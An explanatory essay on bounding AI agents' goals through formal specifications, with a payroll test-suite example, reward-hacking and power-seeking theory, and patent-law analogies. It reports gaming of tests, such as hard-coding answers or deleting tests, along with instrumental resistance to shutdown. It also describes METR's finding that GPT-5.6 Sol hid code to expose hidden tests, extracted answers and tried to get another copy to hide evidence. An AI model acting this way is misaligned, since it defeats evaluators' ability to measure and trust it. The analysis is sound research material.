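# Whether formal specifications can bound what an AI system is permitted to pursue

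## What does it mean to bound what an AI system may pursue?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, sending messages and calling other software. People mostly specify the result they want, such as a booked flight or a repaired program, and let the agent decide how to achieve it. This freedom is what makes an agent useful, since anyone who had to write out every step could write an ordinary script instead. But it also means the agent may use methods that the person would have forbidden had they thought of them.

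Bounding what an AI system may pursue means narrowing its freedom. Researchers have tried to do this by requiring the system to follow a known procedure, by writing limits in a formal language and then enforcing them or proving that the system obeys them, and by building systems that push less hard towards their goals. The vocabulary for comparing such limits is older than AI agents and comes mostly from work in the 1970s and 1980s on concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time.

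### An agent, a test suite and ten plans

A company might have payroll software with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the software on fixed inputs and compare its answers with the expected ones. Some of the tests fail, and the company tells an agent to make them pass. This instruction is an *outcome goal* because it specifies the result but not how to reach it.

Suppose the agent has ten plans to choose from. The plans and the counts are invented for illustration and are not evidence of how likely a real agent is to pick any of them.

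| Plan | Tests pass at the end? | Leaves the test files alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the fault in the payroll code and correct it | yes | yes |
| 2. Rewrite the faulty function from scratch | yes | yes |
| 3. Swap an outside library that causes the fault for a sound version | yes | yes |
| 4. Hard-code the answers: whenever a test's input comes in, return what the test expects | yes | yes |
| 5. Change the expected answers to match the faulty output | yes | no |
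| 6. Delete the failing tests | yes | no |
| 7. Patch the wrong function and run out of time | no | yes |
| 8. Report the fault to the payroll team and stop | no | yes |
| 9. Ask for access to another system and wait for a reply that never comes | no | yes |
| 10. Do nothing | no | yes |

Six of the ten plans reach the goal. If the company adds the rule "do not edit the test files", it rules out plans 5 and 6 and leaves four. Plan 4 is still allowed because it doesn't touch the test files, but the software calculates pay correctly only for the imaginary employees in the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that an agent meets the letter of a goal or rule in a way its author did not intend.

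The company could instead require the system to reproduce the failure, change only the payroll source files, and run the whole suite before committing the change. This is a *method requirement*, a rule that the system must reach the result by a stated or approved procedure. Of the six plans that reach the goal, it permits 1, 2 and 4, which include the cheat, and it excludes plan 3, even though that plan was good.

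### Specifications as sets of histories

An outcome goal and a method requirement look like different sorts of thing, and comparing them takes some common object that both are about. The usual choice is the complete run. Write down the state of the world at the start, the agent's first action, the state that results, the next action, and so on:

h = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …

Such a sequence is called a history, though other authors call it an "execution", "trace" or "trajectory". In *Defining Liveness*, a paper on concurrent programs, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as any set of histories. A program has the property if every history it can produce belongs to the set. Their histories contain only states, but Schneider (2000) points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that sequences of actions or of state/action pairs work equally well. A run that stops is treated as an infinite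 one that repeats its last state forever, so the same definition covers runs that stop and runs that don't.

A *formal specification* states, in a language with exact meaning, which behaviours or results are acceptable, and so picks out a set of permitted histories. The company's outcome goal is the set of all histories that end with the tests passing, whatever happened earlier. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly defines a goal as a set of states, which a trajectory satisfies by reaching any one of them.

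A method requirement sorts histories by their steps. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a framework for checking agents that call software tools, work through an airline's rule that an agent must confirm that the passenger has flown no leg of a reservation before it cancels that reservation. Lightly simplified, their formula reads:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

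One group of researchers counts an agent's run as successful only if the final state shows the intended outcome, which they call utility, and the whole sequence of tool calls follows the rules, which they call conformance. One rule is that before the agent cancels a reservation, an earlier call must have checked the same reservation and returned "nothing flown". Another requires the amount of a refund to derive from a look-up of the reservation. An agent that invents the amount breaks this rule even if the figure happens to be correct, so the rule is a clear example of a limit on method that inspecting the result could not replace.

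### "Never" and "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider sort properties by how a history can fail them. A *safety property* stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. The word "safety" is a technical term here and has no special connection with harm: the bad thing can be as dull as serving two customers in the wrong order. P is a safety property if every history outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

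if h ∉ P, then for some i, h[..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β

where h[..i] is the first i steps of h. "Never edit the test files" fits this definition. Once the agent has written to a test file, the history is outside the set for good, and restoring the file an hour later does not change the fact that the agent edited it.

A *liveness property* stipulates that some "good thing" eventually happens. The stock example is termination, the property that a program finishes at some point. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still come good:

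for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

"The tests pass in the end" is of this kind because, however badly the agent has done so far, there is a continuation in which the tests pass. The definition covers every sequence that one can write down, including physically impossible ones, so even an agent that has wiped the only copy of the code has not yet formally violated the goal.

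This is a precise version of the complaint that outcome goals permit too much. No beginning of a history violates the goal, so an observer can object to a step during the run only by appealing to the limits.

"Never" limits have the opposite weakness, because doing nothing satisfies them. Eight of the ten plans leave the test files alone, but four of those never get the tests to pass. Schneider notes that ruling out more executions can never break a safety property, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits none.

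So the company needs both kinds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", its order to the agent is:

□ ¬edit ∧ ◇□ pass

The company's order requires that the agent never edit the tests, which is a safety property, and that from some moment on the tests pass, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P can be split this way. The safety property is P̄, the smallest one that contains P. It consists of the histories whose every beginning can still be continued into a history in P. The liveness property L contains all histories except those in P̄ but outside P, so the histories in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. For the company's order, P̄ is "never edit the tests".

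Goals are usually liveness properties and limits are usually safety properties, but there are exceptions. Adding a deadline, as in "the tests pass by six o'clock", turns an outcome goal into a safety property, because if a test is still failing at six, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. It is still an outcome goal, since it leaves open how the agent gets the tests to pass. Schneider does the same with computer resources, replacing "nobody waits for ever", which is not a safety property, with "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum", which is. A requirement on how the agent works can also be a liveness property, such as "at some point, tell the payroll team what you changed".

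There are also limits that no set of histories can express. Suppose the company requires that the repair not depend on the expected answers in the test files, which would rule out plan 4. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have written if the answers had been different, and a single history does not contain that information. Schneider argues more generally that whether information passes from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values they take in other possible runs.

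### What a rule leaves out, and the idea of scope

A specification can constrain only the events included in its description of what the agent did. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) imagine an email agent whose log records only when it reads or sends a message. Under the rule, the agent must answer mail from a certain address unless it is a no-reply address. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then sends the answer still satisfies the rule, because the log does not record the leak.

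They suggest forbidding everything by default and permitting the agent only to read and answer email. The leak is then forbidden even if nobody foresaw it. This helps only to the extent that the log is faithful, and Barke and Murali show that one run can produce two logs that disagree. Suppose a rule forbids any agent to acquire a resource twice without a release in between, and an agent hands its resource to a sub-agent. The log may record the release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and only one of these orders satisfies the rule.

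The permitted list, extended to a whole task, is the task's *scope*, the set of actions, targets and effects that somebody has authorised for the system. People mostly state it in words. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. This scope covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the acceptable side effects (such as spending money or accessing data) and the points at which the model must pause for approval. A neighbouring rule bars the model from pursuing any goal that its instructions do not entail, such as self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power or credentials.

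That rule concerns the model's goals, which histories show only indirectly. Two systems with the same histories satisfy the same specifications, even if they work differently inside. A specification of this sort bounds what a system does in pursuing a goal, and it bounds the goal itself only to the extent that the goal affects the system's behavior.

People have proposed three kinds of limits. Limits on methods govern the steps a system must take or avoid. The ban on editing tests is one example. Limits on effects govern what the system may change in the world, whatever steps it takes. Such a limit might require the payroll database to hold the same records afterwards as before. Limits on how far the system pursues a goal require it to stop at an adequate result instead of continuing towards the best one. Researchers call this mild optimisation.

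### Stating a limit, checking it, and making it hold

People tend to confuse three questions about any of these limits: whether anyone can state it exactly, whether anyone can check it, and whether anything makes the system keep to it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, divides the field along these lines into specification, verification and enforcement, and finds problems in each. The formal text may not match what the person meant, the check may rest on an inaccurate model, and blocking one unsafe action may not make the task as a whole safer.

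"Do not cheat" is much harder to state formally than "Do not edit the test files", which means that no file in the test directory ever changes. If a company writes down only the easier rule and hopes that it covers the harder one, it still permits plan 4.

In its standard form, formal verification checks whether a system S running in an environment E satisfies a property Φ, meaning that every history the two can produce together lies in Φ. A failed check usually comes with a counterexample, a particular history that breaks the property. Here S is the agent, E is the code repository with its tools, its network and the colleagues who answer the agent's messages, and Φ is the rule about the test files. Because every possible history must satisfy Φ, an agent that edits the tests in even one run out of ten thousand fails the check.

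The answer is also only as reliable as E, which serves here as a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The procedure that does the checking is called a verifier. If the company has a script that regenerates the test files from the source code, and E omits that script, the company's tests will change despite a valid proof that they never change in E.

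*Enforcement* is the training, pre-release check, or runtime block on actions that makes a specification hold in practice. For safety properties, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) states as a theorem that if a run starts from a compliant history, and a tool call is allowed only when adding it keeps the history compliant, then the whole run complies. This argument doesn't work for a requirement like "the tests pass in the end", because blocking actions can't make the tests pass. Schneider proved that monitors that work by watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties.

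A limit can be strong on two of the three questions and weak on the other. A company that tells an agent "do not edit the test files" has stated its limit well enough, and it can check compliance the next morning by comparing the files with the previous day's copy. But unless the company has also made the files read-only, only the agent's training keeps it from editing them overnight.

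## Why does a goal stated only as an outcome permit too much?

The payroll company could identify the cheating plans in advance because its agent had only ten plans to choose from. A real system chooses among far more plans than anyone can list, and people worried about the consequences long before AI agents existed.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned, after 10 to 20 hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. He then considered a learning machine that controls weapons and has practised on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until its owner goes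 bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy. Before starting such a machine, he wrote, we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His warning applies only to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once the machines have started. A factory owner who checks the warehouse every week stops the machine long before the money runs out.

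### A wider search than the author's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, developed the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* puts it in symbols. A programmer gives the system a score U to maximise and has a separate standard V for what is actually good. The programmer thinks through a set of plans Π_N, finds that plan π₁ has the highest expected score among them, and sees that π₁ is also good by V. But the system searches a larger set Π_M. It contains π₁ and also a plan π₀ that never occurred to the programmer, with

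E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

and with much less of V. The programmer reasoned correctly about every plan in Π_N, so checking that reasoning again would not expose the mistake.

In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should maximise how much better it gets at compressing what it observes. He expected this to produce science and art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that a system could score far higher by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random and then suddenly compress to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that people miss plans like this one, which is worthless and odd, because they look for plans they would like.

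A system that maximises a goal picks the top-scoring plan rather than a random one that fits the goal's wording, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a reason to expect that a plan people overlooked will more likely be unpleasant than pleasant. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* reports his argument that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the goal to extreme values. For example, if a system maximises the number of smiling faces and nothing in the goal fixes their size, the highest-scoring solution makes each face as small as possible.

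Goodhart's law is the tendency for optimising a proxy (a measure that stands in for what people want) to produce perverse ways of scoring well on it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy and lists cases from computing. A program in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A simulated-evolution experiment produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

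The payroll goal differs a little from these because it is pass or fail, so all six successful plans score the same. But finding the fault in the code is slow and may not work, while deleting the failing tests takes a second and almost always works. A system that picks the plan most likely to end in passing tests will therefore delete the failing ones. Arbital makes the same point about goals with a finite target, such as a full cauldron, where a system can keep adding safeguards to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

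### Forbidding one route at a time

Forbidding a bad plan can leave similar plans permitted. In the payroll example, a ban on editing the test files still let the agent hard-code the answers. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this will keep happening. If a search ranks plan X highest and someone adds a penalty that covers X, the next-best plan is often the one most like X that escapes the penalty.

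The page's example is an imaginary system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to giving them cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to research an unlisted one. They penalise forcible drugging by machines, and it plans to pay humans to do the drugging. Each penalty works on the plans the system can find at the time but fails when its search widens. The programmers replace the score U₁ with U₂ = U₁ − P₁, then U₃ = U₂ − P₂, and so on, and each new score has a new bad maximum just outside what the last penalty covers.

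Arbital states three preconditions for a system to respond to a ban on one plan by choosing a close variant. First, the system must choose plans by their results, or by some other search that would favour the variant for the same reason it favoured the banned plan. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list the variants. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is final because one can check every other square and see that none is equivalent to the centre. Third, the system must lack an exact account of what people value. Chess is also rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting how it evaluates positions.

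All three hold for the payroll agent if it selects plans by whether the tests pass. The page also cites human behaviour under law, where outlawing a profitable practice often leads to a similar one that is barely legal. This is decent evidence that the pattern is real, but lawyers and firms have strong reasons to look for loopholes, and a given AI system may not.

The page concludes that a system should use only strategies on an approved list, rather than any strategy not on a forbidden list. Barke and Murali's rule for their email agent follows the same idea. However, an approved list also excludes good strategies that nobody thought to approve.

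Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects in the comments that nobody sensible would build such a system. He thinks a design that maximises a stated quantity minus a few ad hoc penalties is "totally doomed" for many reasons, so he expects people to build systems that do not maximise anything explicit. Yudkowsky answers that those systems will probably also contain a step that takes the maximum over a rich set of options. The two agree about the kind of system the page describes but disagree about whether advanced AI will be of that kind.

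### Resources and the off-switch

Having more money, having more computing power and staying in operation all help with many goals. An agent that seeks one of these because it serves a further goal is pursuing an *instrumental goal*. The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012, holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari games, where keeping the character alive helps both a program that tries to finish the game and one that simply explores.

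The core of the mathematical argument is a count of outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four outcomes. Switching it off now leads to the first, while leaving it on lets it choose among the other three. If its goal is picked at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, there is a three in four chance that the agent must stay on to reach the outcome it ranks highest. This is because staying on leads to more of the outcomes, and it doesn't depend on the agent valuing survival itself.

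Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power, roughly, as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *reward function* is a numerical score for what happens. They show that in many environments with finitely many states, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from perfect optimisers to any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

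These results count over all possible goals, but developers train systems on a small and unusual selection of them. The results also describe a tendency that has exceptions. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* constructs a case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is less likely to be the best action. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It is more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal defences of the thesis nor the theorems establish a version strong enough to support the claim that power-seeking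 AI is a serious existential risk.

The case for bounding what an agent may do needs only a weaker claim than that one, namely that an outcome goal leaves these steps open and that they sometimes help. A payroll agent that collects extra passwords has not violated the instruction "make the tests pass", and the passwords may well be useful. Resisting interruption helps in fewer cases, because the agent has to foresee that someone may stop it before the tests pass, have some means of preventing this, and lose little by using them. An agent with ten minutes of work will rarely meet these conditions, though one with a month of work might.

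Such behaviour is hard to train away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that acquiring power often leads to results that trainers reward, so penalising the cases they notice may teach a system to acquire power discreetly.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model from economics to examine how much harm an incomplete goal can do. The world has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 marks which states s are possible. The person gives a robot a proxy for U that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy score until it is as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

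In a two-attribute example with invented numbers, the payroll company tells an agent to make its software faster and says nothing about money. Let x be the speed, in thousands of payslips a minute, and y the balance of the company's cloud-computing account, in thousands of dollars. The company values one unit of x as much as one unit of y, so its utility is U = x + y. The account starts at 10, and reaching speed x costs x²/10 thousand dollars in rented servers, so each further increase in speed costs more than the last.

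| Speed x (the proxy) | Balance y = 10 − x²/10 | Utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 100 | −990 | −890 |

At first the agent does what the company hoped. Utility peaks at a speed of 5, returns to its starting level at 10, and then falls without limit. The proxy, speed, improves in every row, so someone who watched only speed would miss the decline.

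Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition for this. It concerns the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

which contains the possible states that are worth at least u to the person. If this set is compact for every u (closed, and not stretching to infinity in any direction), then every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense. Name any level of utility, however low, and any attribute that the proxy omits. If that attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation of the proxy will push utility down to the named level or below. The theorem also runs the other way: if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee of harm fails.

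The phrase "can fall far enough" matters because any limit on how far the omitted attribute can fall also limits the loss. If the bank refuses an overdraft, the agent has to stop at a speed of 10 and the company ends where it began. If the bank allows a debt of 30, the company ends at −10.

Compactness also matters. Suppose servers had a flat price, so that a speed of x cost x/2. Utility would then be 10 + x/2, which would rise without limit as x increased, even though the proxy still ignored money. The theorem requires something like diminishing returns or rising costs. Most things people value probably have one or the other, but that is an assumption about the world that the mathematics does not prove.

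"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimizes a proxy that includes only two of them, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two are chosen.

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises completely, so it does not cover an agent that stops at a speed of 5. It also does not apply to a robot that people correct along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its initial value, then any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This limit on effects can also prevent any gain. In the payroll case, the agent could not spend a dollar and so could not raise the speed at all. They also admit that holding a large and unknown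 set of attributes constant is very difficult.

They also analyse regular human correction. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once, since it might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. But if the robot wastes nothing, and people keep replacing the proxy with the attributes that matter most at that moment, utility rises as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the time between corrections. This is Wiener's condition about speed, stated as a mathematical assumption. The scheme also requires the robot to let people change its goal, which an agent with a reason to resist interruption might not do.

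### How rarely a proxy is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a particular economic structure. Skalse and colleagues assume much less and ask a more basic question: can a proxy differ from the true reward at all without giving an agent the chance to gain on one by losing on the other? Write J₁(π) for the expected total of reward 1 under policy π, and J₂(π) likewise. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of available policies has

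J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises reward 1 and lowers reward 2.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner, although it still ignores the kitchen.

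The proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half, and cleans nothing else, has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second has the higher true value, so allowing random choices makes a safe proxy hackable.

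The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues extends this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that an agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. Over such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often an agent takes each action in each state. When two sums weight those frequencies differently, some small change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or almost free of randomness, does not help, because both sets still contain open sets.

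With finitely many policies, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward, is not constant and cannot be hacked. But it may not simplify the true reward much. A world with two states and two actions, for example, has four deterministic policies. A proxy can treat two of them as equal, but one that treats three as equal must treat all four as equal.

This matters for method requirements because a short list of approved procedures is a finite set of policies. But if the only rule is a ban on editing the test files, the agent can still vary everything else, so it faces a slightly smaller problem to which the same theorem applies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards.

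The theorem is a weak forecast of what agents will do. One misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable even if the misranking is that a dishwashing robot could solve climate change while scoring badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues raise this point, call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

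Laidlaw and colleagues later used a less strict test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They count a policy as reward hacking only if it optimises the proxy and does worse by the true reward than a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A proxy can misrank many policies and still be acceptable by this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for proxies repaired by its method. The guarantee is useful but modest, because it ensures only that the agent does no worse than the base policy.

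### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They also cited an experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Four years later, a commercial model cheated often enough to spoil a measurement.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment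 or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several informative long tasks then have no data left. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

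The lowest and highest estimates come from the same runs and differ by a factor of more than 20, only because the highest also counts successes that broke the rules of the task. A grader who looked only at the outcome would have credited the model with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

The factor of 20 is not a rate of cheating. METR gives no overall percentage, but reports that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested in the same agent set-up. Many of the cheats were evidently on the long tasks, which affect the estimate most. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, but it did not run the tasks with and without an explicit method requirement. The findings therefore show that a strong model often finds forbidden ways to reach a result, but not how much a better instruction would help.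 OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Can a system infer the limits nobody stated?

Wiener's factory and Arbital's maximisers pursue a goal exactly as stated because they have no other information about what people want. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about software, employers and cheating. A human programmer told to "make the tests pass" does not need a rule against deleting them, and a model that interprets the instruction in context may not need one either. If so, a goal stated as an outcome implies many limits that it does not state.

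Christiano made an early version of this case in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, although the exchange is not about language models. He imagines a system that predicts what its user would say if asked and acts on the prediction. It does not need a full theory of human values to predict that its user would not order something that kills the user. He also expects that a trained classifier could spot most instructions that people would strongly object to. Yudkowsky answers that a system that searches hard for plans people would approve may find one they approve by mistake. Christiano partly concedes the point, agreeing that the classifier may fail if something optimises the plans to get past it.

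METR's findings are evidence against a strong version of the reply, in which understanding the instruction is enough. Code hidden inside a submission to expose a secret test suite is hard to explain as an innocent misreading of the task. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's tendencies, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR include attempts to get round restrictions and to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A system with no information about what its developers wanted would have no reason to hide anything. More likely, the model can often infer the limit but does not reliably act on that inference.

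A weaker version of the reply still holds. If wording changes how often models cheat, then models respond to instructions, and clearer ones are worth writing. METR also counts violations of stated and unstated limits together as cheating, so its results do not show how often GPT-5.6 Sol broke a stated rule.

METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR adds that a future model that showed much less of this behaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

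## How do patent law and regulation limit aims stated only as results?

Inventors would like to patent a result however anyone reaches it, but American courts mostly refuse. Regulators may want to require a result and leave the method to the firm, and many writers on regulation encourage this. Neither body of law was made for AI systems, and the comparison between a patent and an AI system's goal is only illustrative, but both show what people gain and lose when they insist on a method.

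### Morse's eighth claim

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for a public description of how to make and use the invention. Its numbered claims set out what the inventor owns. Samuel Morse's telegraph patent, reissued in 1848, had eight claims. Seven covered the equipment and system he had designed. In the eighth, he refused to limit himself to that machinery and claimed the use of electromagnetism, "however developed for marking or printing intelligible characters, signs, or letters, at any distances".

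Morse sued Henry O'Reilly, who had built a telegraph line between Louisville and Nashville. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the first seven claims of Morse's patent and rejected the eighth. Chief Justice Taney reasoned that a later inventor might find a simpler and cheaper way to print at a distance by electric current, using no part of Morse's apparatus, and still need Morse's permission to use it. Under the eighth claim, Morse could also use other people's discoveries about electricity without ever describing the improved machine to the public. Taney compared Morse with Robert Fulton, the steamboat inventor, and said nobody would accept that a patent on Fulton's machinery gave him every later way of driving a ship by steam.

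Morse's lawyers relied on an English patent that looked just as broad. James Neilson had found that a furnace burns hotter if the air passes through a heated container before entering, and his patent did not specify the container's shape. Taney answered that the air would be heated whatever the shape. Electric current prints at a distance only when it passes through delicate and carefully adjusted machinery, and Morse had described only one such arrangement. So an inventor may leave out details that make no difference to the result, but must describe the part that makes the invention work. Anyone else may reach the same result by substantially different means.

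Losing the eighth claim did not cost Morse the case, because the Court found that O'Reilly had infringed what remained of the patent.

An essay from the Hoover Institution disputes Taney's reading of the law. It argues that early American patents described the core principle of an invention, and that courts asked whether a rival's device reflected that principle. Taney, it argues, saw patents as monopolies granted by the state and ignored this practice. Even if the essay is right about the history, American courts still cite the rule.

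### The disclosed means "and equivalents thereof"

The ruling did not stop lawyers from claiming functions. *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming* (Lemley, 2013) gives the example of the Wright brothers, who steadied their aeroplane with a single cable that bent the wing and turned the rudder together, but whose patent claimed "means for" moving the parts of the wing. Glenn Curtiss used separate movable flaps, which the pilot controlled independently of the rudder. A court still held that his design fell within the Wrights' patent, and the brothers blocked rival aircraft until the government intervened in 1917.

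In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected claims that described part of an invention only by its function. In 1952 Congress adopted a compromise, now 35 U.S.C. § 112(f). An inventor may claim a means for performing a function without saying what the means is, but courts must read the claim as covering only the means that the patent describes "and equivalents thereof". Lemley gives the example of a "means for processing data". Read literally, the phrase covers every computer, the abacus, and pencil and paper. If the patent describes only an iPad, section 112(f) limits the claim to the iPad and its equivalents.

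The payroll company could likewise tell its agent to make the tests pass by finding and correcting the fault in the code, or by an equivalent means. Rewriting the faulty function would surely qualify. Replacing the faulty outside library probably would too, although the company's stricter rule on method excluded it. Hard-coding the expected answers would not qualify, because it leaves the fault in place. This rule separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones better than either earlier rule, but only because someone who understands payroll software decides what counts as equivalent.

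By 2013, according to Lemley, American judges had been reading "equivalents" narrowly for about fifteen years in patent claims that use the phrase "means for". Technology that did not exist when the patent was issued falls outside the literal claim, so rivals can often design around such claims. Lawyers responded by using the phrase less. One count that Lemley cites found it in 24% of claims in 2001 and in only 7% by 2013.

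Software lawyers kept claims broad by avoiding the phrase "means for". If a patent claims "means for calculating an alarm limit", section 112(f) limits it to the algorithm the inventor described and its equivalents. If it claims "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit", courts at the time did not apply the section, because they read "computer" as describing a physical device. Practically every program runs on a computer, so the word does not narrow the claim, and the patent covers every way of doing the calculation. Lemley estimates that tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of patents take this form, and he proposes that courts apply section 112(f) to them too. He is not a neutral observer, since he discloses that he represented companies in three of the lawsuits he cites, but the wording of the claims is on the public record.

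Congress tied the limit to a form of words, so lawyers changed the words and claimed the same thing. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Courts have since partly closed the gap. Davis (2023), in *Functional Claims in US Patents*, reports that they have begun to apply the limit to claims that avoid the word "means", and quotes a 2019 ruling that generic terms such as "module" and "device" often serve the same purpose.

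### Twenty-six antibodies out of millions

A broad claim can also fail because the inventor has not taught others enough to justify it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its effect. Amgen had identified 26 such antibodies by their chemical make-up, but it claimed all antibodies that bind to certain places on the protein and block it, a class that might contain millions more.

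Amgen argued that it had told scientists how to find the other antibodies. They could generate many antibodies and test which ones bind and block, or change a few building blocks of a known antibody and test the result. The Court unanimously called these methods "little more than two research assignments" and held the claims invalid. It borrowed a comparison from a group of law professors, in which an inventor finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers of 20 positions each, or about 10¹³⁰ possible settings. The inventor then claims every combination that opens the lock and tells others to find the rest by trying settings at random.

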